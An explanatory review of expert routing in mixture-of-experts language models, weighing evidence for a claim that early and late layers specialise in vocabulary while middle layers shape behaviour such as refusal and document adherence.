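# Expert specialisation by layer in mixture-of-experts language models: vocabulary at the ends, behaviour in the middle

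## How mixture-of-experts models work, and the claim about depth

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that uses only some of its parameters on any given input. In a mixture-of-experts language model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router. The router is a small linear map that scores the experts for each token (a word or a piece of one), and these scores determine which few experts process it. This design lets developers enlarge a model without a matching rise in the computation per token. Unlike an ordinary network, it also lets researchers log which experts ran for each token at each layer and look for signs that the experts specialise.

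In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (2026, first posted in September 2025), Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues proposed that this division depends on depth. They suggest that experts near the two ends of a model mainly respond to vocabulary, while experts in the middle shape behaviour such as refusing a harmful request. If they are right, anyone trying to change a behaviour by switching experts on or off can search about a third of the layers instead of all of them.

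### One token's path through the model

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary. In GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight models, that vocabulary has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and each token is represented by a vector of 2,880 numbers. The vector starts as a row from an embedding table, which has one row per vocabulary entry. The same entry always gets the same row, so the starting vector identifies the token but carries no information about its context. Every layer then reads from this vector and adds to it, and the running vector is called the residual stream.

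Each layer adds two updates to the stream. The first comes from attention, the only step in which tokens exchange information. For example, attention can add information about a noun to the vector for the "it" that refers to it. The second comes from the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) explains that the token's vector already contains the relevant context by then. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts replace the one large feed-forward network that an ordinary "dense" model has in each layer.

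In the common form that *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes, an expert consists of three linear maps and an activation function. Two of the maps each project the input vector to a new width. The expert applies the activation function to one of the results, multiplies the two entry by entry, and uses the third map to return the product to the original width.

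For the router, write h for the token's vector at this point, after a normalisation step that brings it to a standard size, and W for a matrix with one row per expert. The scores are

z = W h

and a softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Top-k routing keeps the k experts with the highest pᵢ and discards the rest. The layer then mixes the outputs of the survivors:

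output = Σ gᵢ · Expertᵢ(h), over the k selected experts, with gᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of the selected p)

Take a toy layer with four experts, k = 2 and a token whose vector has just two entries, h = (1, 1).

| Expert | Row of W | Score z | exp(z) | p | Weight g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 | – |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | – |
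| 4 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Experts 2 and 4 run. If expert 2 returns (1, 0) and expert 4 returns (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (0.73, 0.54), and the residual stream moves from (1, 1) to (1.73, 1.54). Expert 1 had a probability of 14% but contributes nothing. If its score had been 1.1 instead of 0.5, it would have replaced expert 4. Every layer has this cutoff, so a count of which experts ran doesn't show how close the scores were.

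Models differ in how they weight the selected experts. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) gives an equation in which the selected experts keep their original probabilities, here 0.61 and 0.22. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) applies the softmax to the selected scores alone, and OpenAI does the same. This gives 0.73 and 0.27, the same as rescaling the original probabilities, because the common denominator cancels. Neither choice changes which experts run, so counts of expert use mean much the same thing from model to model, but the weights are less comparable.

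The next layer repeats these steps with its own router and experts, so expert 7 in one layer is unrelated to expert 7 in another. After the last layer, an output matrix compares the final stream with one vector per vocabulary entry to produce a score for each entry, and a last softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In GPT-OSS, the input and output tables each have 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns, for a total of 1.16 billion parameters. The argument about depth is based on the fact that the model's processing of a token starts at one vocabulary table and ends at the other.

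### Shared experts, load balancing and layers without experts

Some models add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) is an early source for the design. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) writes the layer's output as the sum of the layer's input, the outputs of the shared experts, and the weighted outputs of the routed experts. The shared experts are meant to handle what all tokens need, so that the routed experts can specialise.

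Tests of shared experts have found little benefit. Muennighoff and colleagues trained two models of equal size and compute, one with 4 active experts out of 32 and the other with 3 out of 31 plus one shared expert. The second did slightly worse, which they attributed to having fewer possible expert combinations per layer (4,495 instead of 35,960). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also records no measurable gain in quality. Some developers still use shared experts. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists one for Gemma-4-26B-A4B and none for Qwen3-30B-A3B or GPT-OSS-20B.

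Studies of specialisation miss the role of shared experts, which run on every token. Routing logs therefore show no variation in their use, and changing the router's scores has no direct effect on them. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), for example, switches off other experts but leaves the shared ones unchanged.

Load balancing is a training pressure that spreads tokens evenly over the experts of a layer. Without it, routers tend to collapse onto a few favourites. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with no such pressure and watched its first layer send every token to a single expert; a second expert later picked up some of the traffic, and the others stayed almost idle. *DeepSeekMoE* adds a practical worry: when experts sit on different devices, an overloaded one holds up the rest. The usual remedy is an extra term in the training loss,

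L = N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one choice per token, an even spread gives L = 1, and sending everything to one expert with full confidence gives L = 4. Muennighoff and colleagues add this term with a weight of 0.01. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) relies mostly on a different device, a bias on each expert's score that training adjusts up or down.

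Balancing the load conflicts with specialisation. An expert that handled only computer code would sit idle through most prose, and the load-balancing loss penalises that. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect this penalty is one reason earlier work found so little specialisation. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) partly supports this. Models that had to balance the load within each small slice of a training batch hardly specialised by subject and only somewhat by token, whereas balancing over the whole batch produced many experts that each took more than 20% of the selections on mathematical text. Differences between two models' experts can therefore come from how their developers balanced the load rather than from depth.

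Some models have no experts in their first layer or layers, so even their earliest experts receive input that dense layers have already processed. The DeepSeekMoE design keeps an ordinary dense network just after the embedding. A model in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) has two dense layers followed by 48 with experts. Designers probably do this because tokens are harder to spread evenly among experts in the lowest layers. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) illustrates the difficulty by comparing the allocation of tokens in layer 0 with that in layer 52. One plausible cause is that the stream in the lowest layers is still close to the embedding, so the router sorts tokens by word, and some words are far more frequent than others. Mellum 2, however, has experts in every layer; its developers chose this after finding that including dense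 layers slowed the model without a matching gain in quality.

### The models that recur

Fayyaz and colleagues used the six models below, most of which also appear in other studies of routing. The configurations come from the developers' reports. The two reports not yet introduced are the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024). The layer counts for OLMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE follow from the model-wide totals of 1,024 and 512 experts that Fayyaz and colleagues list.

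| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | k | Share of a layer's experts used per token | Parameters, active / total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 1.3B / 6.9B |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 13B / 47B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 3B / 30B |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 3.6B / 20.9B |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36 | 128 | 4 | 3.1% | 5.1B / 116.8B |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 6.6B / 42B |

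The fifth column also serves as a baseline, since it shows how often an expert would run if routing were random. The models have different numbers of layers, so comparing them requires relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers. Early, middle and late mean the first, second and last third of the layers. The middle third is sixteen layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B and about five in OLMoE, so the middle of a small model can only be divided coarsely.

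The leading open models of 2026 are far larger. Deng reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active for each token, and that in almost every layer its router picks 16 of 896 experts while two shared experts process every token. It has 24 times as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B and about 400 times as many as OLMoE, and at least seven times as many experts per layer as any model in the table. A depth pattern found in the six smaller models may not carry over unchanged to models this large.

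### The claim and its three parts

Fayyaz and colleagues claim, in a single paragraph towards the end of their results, that the experts most responsible for safety and for keeping to a supplied document cluster in the middle layers. They say that early and late layers specialise mainly in vocabulary, so high-level behaviour takes shape mostly in the middle layers.

They support the first of those sentences with their own comparison of expert use in contrasting texts. For the claim about vocabulary, they cite Muennighoff and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, who were studying other things.

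There was reason to expect this pattern before anyone had looked for behaviour in the routing. Jiang and colleagues observed that the hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream) in Mixtral's first and last layers correlate strongly with the input and output embeddings respectively. At the first layer, the stream holds the token's embedding plus the result of one attention step. The router is a linear map, so if the embedding dominates that sum, the scores depend almost entirely on the token, and the same word will go to the same experts nearly every time. At the last layer, the stream has to match the output vector of whichever token comes next, so late routing should follow that token. In the middle layers, the vector is no longer close to the input token's embedding and not yet close to the next token's output vector, so routing there could depend on meaning, intent or instructions.

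This argument is reasonable for the early and late layers but weak for the middle ones. It explains why vocabulary should matter less at mid-depth, but not why refusal in particular should be handled there. It also treats two senses of vocabulary as one. Early layers are close to the token the model has just read, and late layers are close to the token it is about to produce, so a researcher who tests a late layer only against the token just read could miss real specialisation.

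The claim raises three questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others. One is whether routing in the first and last layers tracks token identity, and how much more closely it does so than routing in the middle layers. This part of the claim has the best theoretical backing.

It is also unclear what the middle layers do. Experts there may be used at different rates in refusals and compliant answers because they help produce the refusal, or because the two sets of texts differ in wording, topic or tone. The contrast with the end layers is also less clear than it sounds. Refusals typically use the same few words, so a late expert that only followed output vocabulary would run more often in refusals too.

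The last, practical question is whether acting on the middle layers works best. Positive answers to the other two questions would not guarantee that it does. Every layer adds to the stream that all later routers take as input, so a change in an early layer can alter routing in every layer after it, while a change in a late layer has fewer layers after it that could undo it. Fayyaz and colleagues did not compare interventions on the middle layers with interventions on the ends. They ranked experts by how much their use differed between the contrasting texts, regardless of layer, and altered the top-ranked ones. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they switched off 500 of 6,144 experts to keep answers closer to a document. Their steering results show that the selected set of experts has an effect, but not how much of it comes from the middle layers.

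## Measuring how closely each layer's routing follows vocabulary

If the layers at the two ends of a model route by vocabulary, they should send a given word to the same experts whatever sentence it appears in. This is easy to count from routing logs, and Muennighoff and colleagues did so across the layers of OLMoE. Fayyaz and colleagues cite two studies for the vocabulary part of their claim. One is the OLMoE study, and the other is the Mixtral report by Jiang and colleagues, who examined routing in a different way.

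### A score for one expert and one token

Muennighoff and colleagues define the vocabulary specialisation of expert Eᵢ on token x as

specialisation(Eᵢ, x) = N(x, Eᵢ) / N(x)

Here N(x) is the number of times x occurs in the text, and N(x, Eᵢ) is the number of those occurrences that the router sends to Eᵢ. Suppose a word occurs 40 times, and the router sends 36 of those occurrences to one of OLMoE's 64 experts and the other four to four different experts. The first expert scores 36/40 = 90%, the four others score 2.5% each, and the remaining 59 score zero. Random routing would give each expert a score of about 1/64, or 1.6%.

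Every token in OLMoE runs through eight experts, so a researcher has to decide which of them to count. With k = 1, only the expert with the highest router probability counts. With k = 8, all eight count, which is closer to what the model computes but raises the chance rate to 8/64, or 12.5%. Because chance rates differ, raw scores aren't comparable between the two settings or between models with different numbers of experts. In Mixtral, which runs two experts out of eight, random routing gives 25% when both are counted.

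The token x can be the one the model has just read or the one that comes next. The next token is the right choice for late layers, because they are closer to the output. It can be taken from the actual text or from the model's own prediction.

The measure requires a minimum token count, because a token that occurs once automatically gives its expert a score of 100%. Muennighoff and colleagues listed only example tokens that appeared at least ten times. That threshold is still low, because under random routing a token that occurs ten times has about an even chance of going to the same expert at least twice, which gives a score of 20%. Moderate scores for rare tokens therefore mean little, though chance would almost never produce a score of 90%.

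Each layer's score is the average of its experts' scores. With k = 1, a token's scores over the 64 experts always add up to 100%, so their plain mean is always 1.6%, however specialised the routing is. An informative average has to give more weight to the tokens that each expert receives. In the example above, weighting each expert's score by its share of the occurrences gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.025, or about 81%. The formula doesn't specify the weighting, so two studies could report different layer averages from the same logs.

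A high score also doesn't show that the router responds to the token itself rather than to its meaning. "Sunday" means much the same thing in every sentence, so a router that responded to meaning would send it to the same expert just as reliably. Only tokens whose role changes with context, such as words with two meanings or fragments that occur in many words, can separate the two explanations.

### OLMoE: specialisation rises with depth

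On a sample of web text, Muennighoff and colleagues found that vocabulary specialisation is higher in later layers, and that routing in those layers follows the predicted token more than the input token. Their explanation is that the next-token prediction is still uncertain in early layers, so early routers have little information about it. These results are good evidence that late routing follows the output vocabulary, at least in this model.

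OLMoE's specialisation scores rise with depth, which gives little support to the "early" half of the claim. If both ends of the model were more specialised than the middle, a plot of specialisation against depth would be U-shaped.

The middle of the model also has experts with strong preferences for particular words. The table shows some of them in layer 7, the eighth of OLMoE's sixteen layers (numbering starts at zero). All scores use k = 1, so chance is 1.6%.

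| Expert in layer 7 | Input tokens | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Christmas (100% each) | days (91%), month (88%), week (84%) |
| 3 | brother (91%), daughter (78%), father (72%) | hood (36%), mother (35%), boy (29%) |
| 43 | Iraq (95%), Iran (92%), Lebanon (90%) | geographic terms |
| 7 | Jesus (98%), God (90%), Holy (80%) | Him (94%), glory (72%), Lord (68%) |
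| 23 | Therefore (55%), So (46%), But (38%) | Republican (50%), Jack (47%), So (38%) |

These are the highest-scoring tokens for each expert, and typical ones will score lower. Even so, a router halfway through the model sends every "Sunday" in the sample to the same first-choice expert. The tokens in each group are also related in meaning, with groups for weekdays and holidays, relatives, countries, and religion. The formula counts such an expert as a vocabulary expert, but it could equally be called a topic expert. A sharp division between vocabulary at the ends and something more abstract in the middle is therefore hard to defend for OLMoE.

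Muennighoff and colleagues also measured how much of the text from each source goes to each expert. In layer 0, one expert is among the eight selected for nearly every token from arXiv, a collection of scientific papers, while general web text spreads much more evenly over the experts. Common words such as "the" occur in both sources, so a router that used only the token could hardly treat them so differently. A single attention step apparently gives layer 0 enough context to tell the sources apart.

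### When the routing settles, and why layer 0 is different

OLMoE also measures when each layer's routing stopped changing, using the model's released checkpoints from throughout training. Router saturation is the share of a token's experts at an intermediate checkpoint that the final model also selects for that token, averaged over all tokens. If five of a token's eight experts at the checkpoint are also among its final eight, that token contributes 62.5%. Random routing would give 12.5%.

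After 1% of training, saturation for the top eight experts had reached about 60% in some layers, and after 40% of training it reached about 80%. The single highest-ranked expert took longer to settle. Later layers settled sooner than early ones, and layer 0 settled much more slowly than all the others. Muennighoff and colleagues link layer 0's slow settling to the difficulty of balancing its load, since one expert can suddenly receive far more tokens than the rest if tokens keep changing experts.

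They do not identify the cause. The result is a little surprising if layer 0 only sorts tokens by their embeddings, since that looks like the easiest task in the model. One possible reason is that the embeddings keep changing during training and the first router takes them almost directly as input. Saturation can't explain the result, because it measures when a layer's routing became stable, not what the routing depends on.

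### Mixtral: syntax, and a hint about the first layer

Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialised in subjects such as mathematics or biology. They recorded which experts Mixtral selected for different parts of the Pile, a large text collection, at layers 0 (the first), 15 and 31 (the last). They found no clear specialisation by topic. At all three layers, the distribution of selected experts was very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. It differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems, most visibly at the first and last layers.

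"Mixtral of Experts" concludes that the router shows "some structured syntactic behavior", based on a few passages with each token coloured by its expert. The word "self" in Python code often went through the same expert, as did "Question" in English, even though each consisted of several tokens. The router also sent code indentation to fixed experts, most clearly in the first and last layers (0 and 31). This suggests that routing in those layers follows the token more closely, but the evidence comes from inspecting examples. The paper does not compute a score for how closely routing follows vocabulary.

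They also counted how often two consecutive tokens have the same first-choice expert. With eight experts, this would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. This measurement bears more directly on the question, although they reported it because it can help make models faster.

| Layer | Consecutive tokens with the same first-choice expert, range over eight text sources |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6–14.9% |
| 15 | 23.6–28.4% |
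| 31 | 19.7–26.3% |

Neighbouring tokens usually differ but share a sentence and a topic, so routing by context should send them to the same expert much more often than routing by token. On this reading, layer 0 follows the token and layer 15 follows the context much more. Layer 31 repeats experts less often than layer 15 for most sources, though slightly more often for books and Wikipedia. The layer 0 result is probably the best support in either cited study for the "early" half of the claim, but it is indirect, because routing by anything that changes from one token to the next, such as part of speech, would also keep repeats near chance.

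### What the later summary changed

Neither of these two studies quite fits the description by Fayyaz and colleagues, who write that they "attribute early and late layers mainly to vocabulary specialization". The OLMoE analysis supports this for late layers, though these mostly follow the predicted token, and it found lower specialisation in early layers. The Mixtral analysis treats the first and last layers alike, but it describes syntax and closeness to the embeddings.

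They are more accurate in their background section, where they say that OLMoE's later layers specialise in output tokens, and that Mixtral's choice of experts depends more on syntax than on subject, particularly in the first and last layers. The later sentence merges these two findings into a single pattern that neither study measured.

Muennighoff and colleagues also used their score to compare the two models and found weaker vocabulary specialisation in Mixtral than in OLMoE. They suspect that Mistral AI "upcycled" Mixtral, starting all the experts in a layer as copies of one dense network from an earlier model. Experts that start out identical may remain similar throughout training. Findings about Mixtral's first and last layers may therefore not apply to models trained from scratch, or vice versa.

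A direct test would compute the score for both input and predicted tokens at every layer of several models. If the claim is right, input-token scores should be high in the first third of the layers, predicted-token scores should be high in the last third, and both should be lower in the middle.

### Routing by token regardless of context

The strongest evidence that routers follow individual tokens comes from *OpenMoE* (2024), a report on a family of open models with up to 32 experts per layer. *OpenMoE* found that word fragments such as "ed", which ends words as different as "preferred" and "led", each went overwhelmingly to a few fixed experts, a pattern it calls context-independent specialisation. Similar tokens also shared experts: one expert tended to receive "can", "will" and "would", and another "has", "have" and "had". A third tended to receive equals signs and line breaks, which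 made it appear to specialise in code and mathematics, where both are common. These routing patterns formed very early in training and persisted when the developers changed the data mixture and the training objective.

Since "ed" contributes something different to each word, this is better evidence for routing by token than OLMoE's "Sunday". But it doesn't support the claim about depth. The plots show the third layer with experts, because the developers saw no significant differences across layers. In the 8B model only every sixth layer has experts, so the third of these has at least twelve layers below it. Token routing is strong there and about equally strong elsewhere, which suggests that the model routes by vocabulary at every depth.

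*OpenMoE* also reports the pattern in DeepSeekMoE but not in Mixtral, and likewise suggests that upcycling explains the difference. The OpenMoE models were weak. The 8B model scored about 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. A model this weak may have had less information about context to route by than a stronger one.

### Parts of speech

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, ran 5,000 English sentences through six models and compared the routing with each word's part of speech, a category between the single token and the topic. For each part of speech and layer, they found the k experts that handle the most tokens and computed the share of that part of speech's tokens that these experts receive. They also trained a small classifier to predict a token's part of speech using only the list of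 experts it passed through.

| Model | Share under even routing | Measured share, averaged over layers | Accuracy of part-of-speech guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 25.0% | 51.9% | 86% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25.0% | 50.2% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12.5% | 48.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 9.4% | 43.6% | 80% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 6.7% | 38.9% | 82% |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 48.8% | 75% |

All six models route by part of speech far more than they would if they spread tokens evenly across experts. The pattern is especially clear for punctuation, 85% of which goes to just two experts at one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE. The comparison with even routing somewhat overstates the effect, since an expert that receives many tokens of every kind raises the share for every part of speech.

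It is less clear that the routers respond to grammar. Guessing each word's most common part of speech is right 91% of the time, more often than the classifier on any model. The researchers also divided their data token by token, so the test sentences shared words with the training data, and the classifier could have learned which paths belong to which words. The accuracies can still serve here as a rough measure of how much information about word identity the routing carries.

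In a follow-up test, Antoine and colleagues retrained the classifier while withholding the routing of more and more layers, starting from either the first layer or the last. For DBRX, DeepSeekMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, losing the early layers hurt accuracy more, and they conclude that the early layers of these models carry more information about the token. They don't draw this conclusion for Mixtral, OLMoE or Qwen1.5-MoE. The test therefore gives some support for the claim about early layers in half of the models, but not in the two that Fayyaz and colleagues cited. It used only tokens that the models read, not tokens they generated, so it could have missed late layers whose routing follows the output.

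Most of these measurements come from base models, while people usually want to steer chat models. The measurements should still mostly apply to chat models, because Antoine and colleagues found nearly identical routing in the base and chat versions of Mixtral, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that chat training hardly changed the load on each of OLMoE's experts.

### How different the experts are at each depth

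Routing logs show which expert receives each token, but not whether the choice matters. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* compares experts by their weights and by their outputs when all of them process the same token. In Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, the experts within a layer become less alike with depth until the last layer, where their outputs are suddenly more similar. In xAI's Grok-1, by contrast, the experts have very different weights but give similar outputs in every layer.

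The same study also includes a small training experiment with six 24-layer models. One has experts in every layer, and each of the other five has an ordinary dense network in place of the experts at one layer.

| Layer without experts | Average score on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| none | 39.84 |
| 1 | 39.42 |
| 6 | 38.55 |
| 12 | 38.21 |
| 18 | 37.99 |
| 24 | 38.94 |

The loss was smallest at the first layer, increased up to layer 18, and fell again at the last layer. The differences are under two points and each model had only one run, so the order of the layers could be partly noise. The result does agree with the similarity measurements, and at first sight it resembles the proposed depth pattern, in which the first and last layers differ from the middle ones.

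Neither result shows that the experts divide up vocabulary, since experts can also differ by topic or behaviour. The experiment does suggest that separate experts matter less at the very ends of the model, even if the router sorts tokens neatly there. The greatest loss came at layer 18 of 24, in the last third.

### Repeats on newer models

Later studies have not reproduced a simple U-shape. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) re-examined OLMoE and measured how far the data each expert receives differs from the average for its layer. This selectivity peaked at two depths instead of rising steadily. The paper also measured which words each expert promotes in the output. That measure rose sharply in late layers, which again supports the claim that late-layer experts specialise by vocabulary.

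Two studies of small experimental models give conflicting evidence about the early layers. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes a four-layer model in which layer 0 handles spelling and word fragments, layer 1 handles themes such as weather and law, and the later layers handle structure, tense and abstract meaning. This fits the idea that early layers follow vocabulary, but the last layer doesn't return to vocabulary, and the paper attributes the neat categories to its special training method.

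*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used eight layers of 1,024 experts each. Layer 0 was the most selective, with its router giving the top expert an average probability of 29%, against 9% in the last layer. It also spread tokens least evenly across its experts, which would fit sorting by word. However, 86% of the experts used for "bank" differed between texts about rivers and texts about finance. The token was the same in both, so routing clearly depended more on meaning. *OpenMoE* found the opposite with "ed", so whether routing follows the token or its meaning seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on the token.

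In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tried to explain in plain language when each expert runs in GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models that Fayyaz and colleagues steered. They then tested how well a language model could predict the routing from these explanations. Explanations based on which tokens occur with which experts scored 0.30, while those based on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's vector into many specific patterns, scored 0.49. Token identity thus accounts for part of the routing, but context adds a good deal. Part of the gap could also come from experts that follow the next word, if the token lists cover only words already read.

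Lasy and colleagues also asked whether each expert has a single subject. They took the twenty features that best predict an expert and grouped them by meaning. Features on a single subject would form one group, and random features would form about 17. The average was 11.3 groups in layer 20 of 24 in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Experts in late layers therefore respond to a mixture of largely unrelated things.

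The vocabulary score measures where a token goes, not what else its expert handles, so one expert can score 90% on "Sunday" and on a hundred unrelated words. Switching off an expert because of its link to one word would also remove it from all the others.

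## Reading what experts in each layer contribute to the output

Routing logs don't show what an expert does with the tokens it receives. A router can select an expert that returns a vector close to zero, and two experts that receive the same tokens can push the prediction in opposite directions. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts regardless of what those experts compute. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found that "apple" went to largely the same first-layer experts in everyday text and in text about coding, with less overlap in later layers. This supports the claim that early routing follows vocabulary.

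In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the router weights of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B with what those experts contributed to the output. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the combined output of a layer's experts into patterns. Because the output is a weighted sum, they could calculate how much each of the eight active experts added to each pattern. At layer 30 of 48, the highest router weight averaged 23%, but the largest contributor to a pattern supplied 51% of what the experts added to it.

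Lists of routed tokens can also fail to show an expert's role. The most prominent tokens for expert 72 in that layer were "the", "and" and "of", but some of its patterns concerned exercise and health and others concerned algorithms. One pattern appeared only at the "<=" sign in a binary search.

### From an expert's output to words

The logit lens is the usual way to see what an expert contributes. It multiplies the expert's output vector by the output matrix, which the model itself applies only after the last layer. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the expert promotes. The method makes sense because the final residual stream includes everything the experts have added.

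In the toy layer described earlier, expert 4 returned (0, 2). If the output vectors for "cat", "dog" and "the" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), their scores are 0, 2 and −2, so the expert promotes "dog" and suppresses "the".

The method is unreliable in early layers. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it assumes that a vector from the middle of the network is already in the format the output layer expects. An early expert may instead write information for later layers to process. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in two dense models, the top guess was often the input token in more than half the layers. A researcher could easily mistake that for vocabulary specialisation. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early guesses mostly fall outside the thousand most common tokens, probably because most of the vocabulary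 does. Random guesses would look much the same. These tests used the whole residual stream, but a single expert's output passes through the same matrix and has the same problem.

### Probing single neurons

The most extensive study of expert outputs is *The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee. They began with neurons, the entries of the vector that an expert's last linear map takes as input. In dense models, a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret.

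Researchers tested 12 models on 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX (a typesetting language), computer code and plain text. For each concept, they picked the few neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a simple classifier on only those neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a classifier using one neuron often did nearly as well as one using 64, while dense models usually needed several neurons. OLMoE outperformed a related dense model that has about seven times as many active parameters. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, had less clear-cut neurons than models that use a smaller share.

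The comparison somewhat favours mixture-of-experts models. Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any expert in any layer, so OLMoE had 1,024 candidates and the dense relative had 32. They also tested each expert only on tokens routed to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. Their result still gives some reason to treat whole experts as meaningful units, as they did next.

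### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, roughly a thousand experts. For each expert, they ranked 32-token excerpts by its largest contribution, measured as its router weight times the length of its output vector. A language model read 20 top excerpts, along with the tokens the expert promoted, and wrote a one-sentence label. It then used the label to judge 20 further excerpts, half of them from other experts in the same layer. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were correct with the share of true cases found, and has a maximum of 1.

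These scores are less impressive given that, as Lasy and colleagues point out, always answering "yes" on a balanced test scores 0.67. In their stricter test, only 15% of the examples were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.26. The same labelling method scored 0.38 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.31 on OLMoE, where looking up each expert's most frequent tokens did better, at 0.34. The labels therefore describe what an expert does when its effect is largest, and miss much of what it does otherwise.

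Some labels were also too narrow. One expert in OLMoE's last layer handles verbs after words such as "can" and "to", but the language model labelled it as predicting verbs of achievement because a few excerpts contained words like "prevail". That label scored 0.18.

As a further check, Herbst and colleagues wrote sentences to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts and measured how much each expert added to the score of an expected word. The matching expert was usually among the top eight contributors in its layer. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this result shows little more than that the router selected the matching expert. The router left that expert out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts.

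### What the labels show at each depth

Herbst and colleagues describe a loose progression from word-building in early layers, through grammar, to subject knowledge and finally formatting. They illustrate it with these experts:

| Role | Expert | Position | Typical contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-building | OLMoE layer 1, expert 57 | 2nd of 16 layers | Continues chemical terms after pieces such as "amine" |
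| Grammar | ERNIE layer 15, expert 0 | 16th of 28 | Promotes "like" after "and" in "boots and the like" |
| Subject knowledge | OLMoE layer 4, expert 3 | 5th of 16 | Promotes "patents" and "inventor" in legal text |
| Operation | OLMoE layer 15, expert 17 | 16th of 16 | Closes brackets in LaTeX formulas |

The patent expert doesn't fit the progression, because it sits in the first third of the model. Other labels in OLMoE's layer 4 also refer to topics, such as family life, video games, and psychology and religion, but those in layer 1 mostly describe word fragments, suffixes and names. If OLMoE has an early vocabulary stage, it seems to finish well before the end of the first third.

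The labels for ERNIE are closer to the pattern that Fayyaz and colleagues proposed. Most experts in layer 4 handle word pieces or symbols in code. In layer 15, many deal with conditions, quantities or people's occupations. By layer 25, many complete particular words; one responds to the letter "j" by predicting the letters that follow. However, these are only three layers of one model. The language model that wrote the labels was also given the promoted tokens, which are most readable in late layers, and this may have led it to describe late experts by the words they predict.

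Some of the labels for OLMoE's layer 7 agree with the routing results of Muennighoff and colleagues. The labels for experts 3, 7 and 43 mention family relationships, religious terminology and geopolitical entities, which match the words the router sent to these experts.

### Two specialisation scores for OLMoE

To avoid relying on labels, Herbst and colleagues also scored how specialised each expert was. They sorted OLMoE's vocabulary separately into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 groups of tokens with similar output vectors. One of the 10 groups contains a broad set of word stems, while one of the 5,000 contains little more than words about bees and honey.

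For each expert, let P be the share of its tokens that fall in each group, and let Q be the average of these shares over all experts in the layer. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

S = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q) / 2

D(P‖M) = Σ P(c) · log₂(P(c) / M(c)), summed over the groups c

The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer average and 1 if the two have no groups in common. An expert that used only one group would score 0.31 if the layer had two equally common groups and 0.76 if it had ten. Herbst and colleagues subtract the score an expert would get by drawing the same number of tokens at random.

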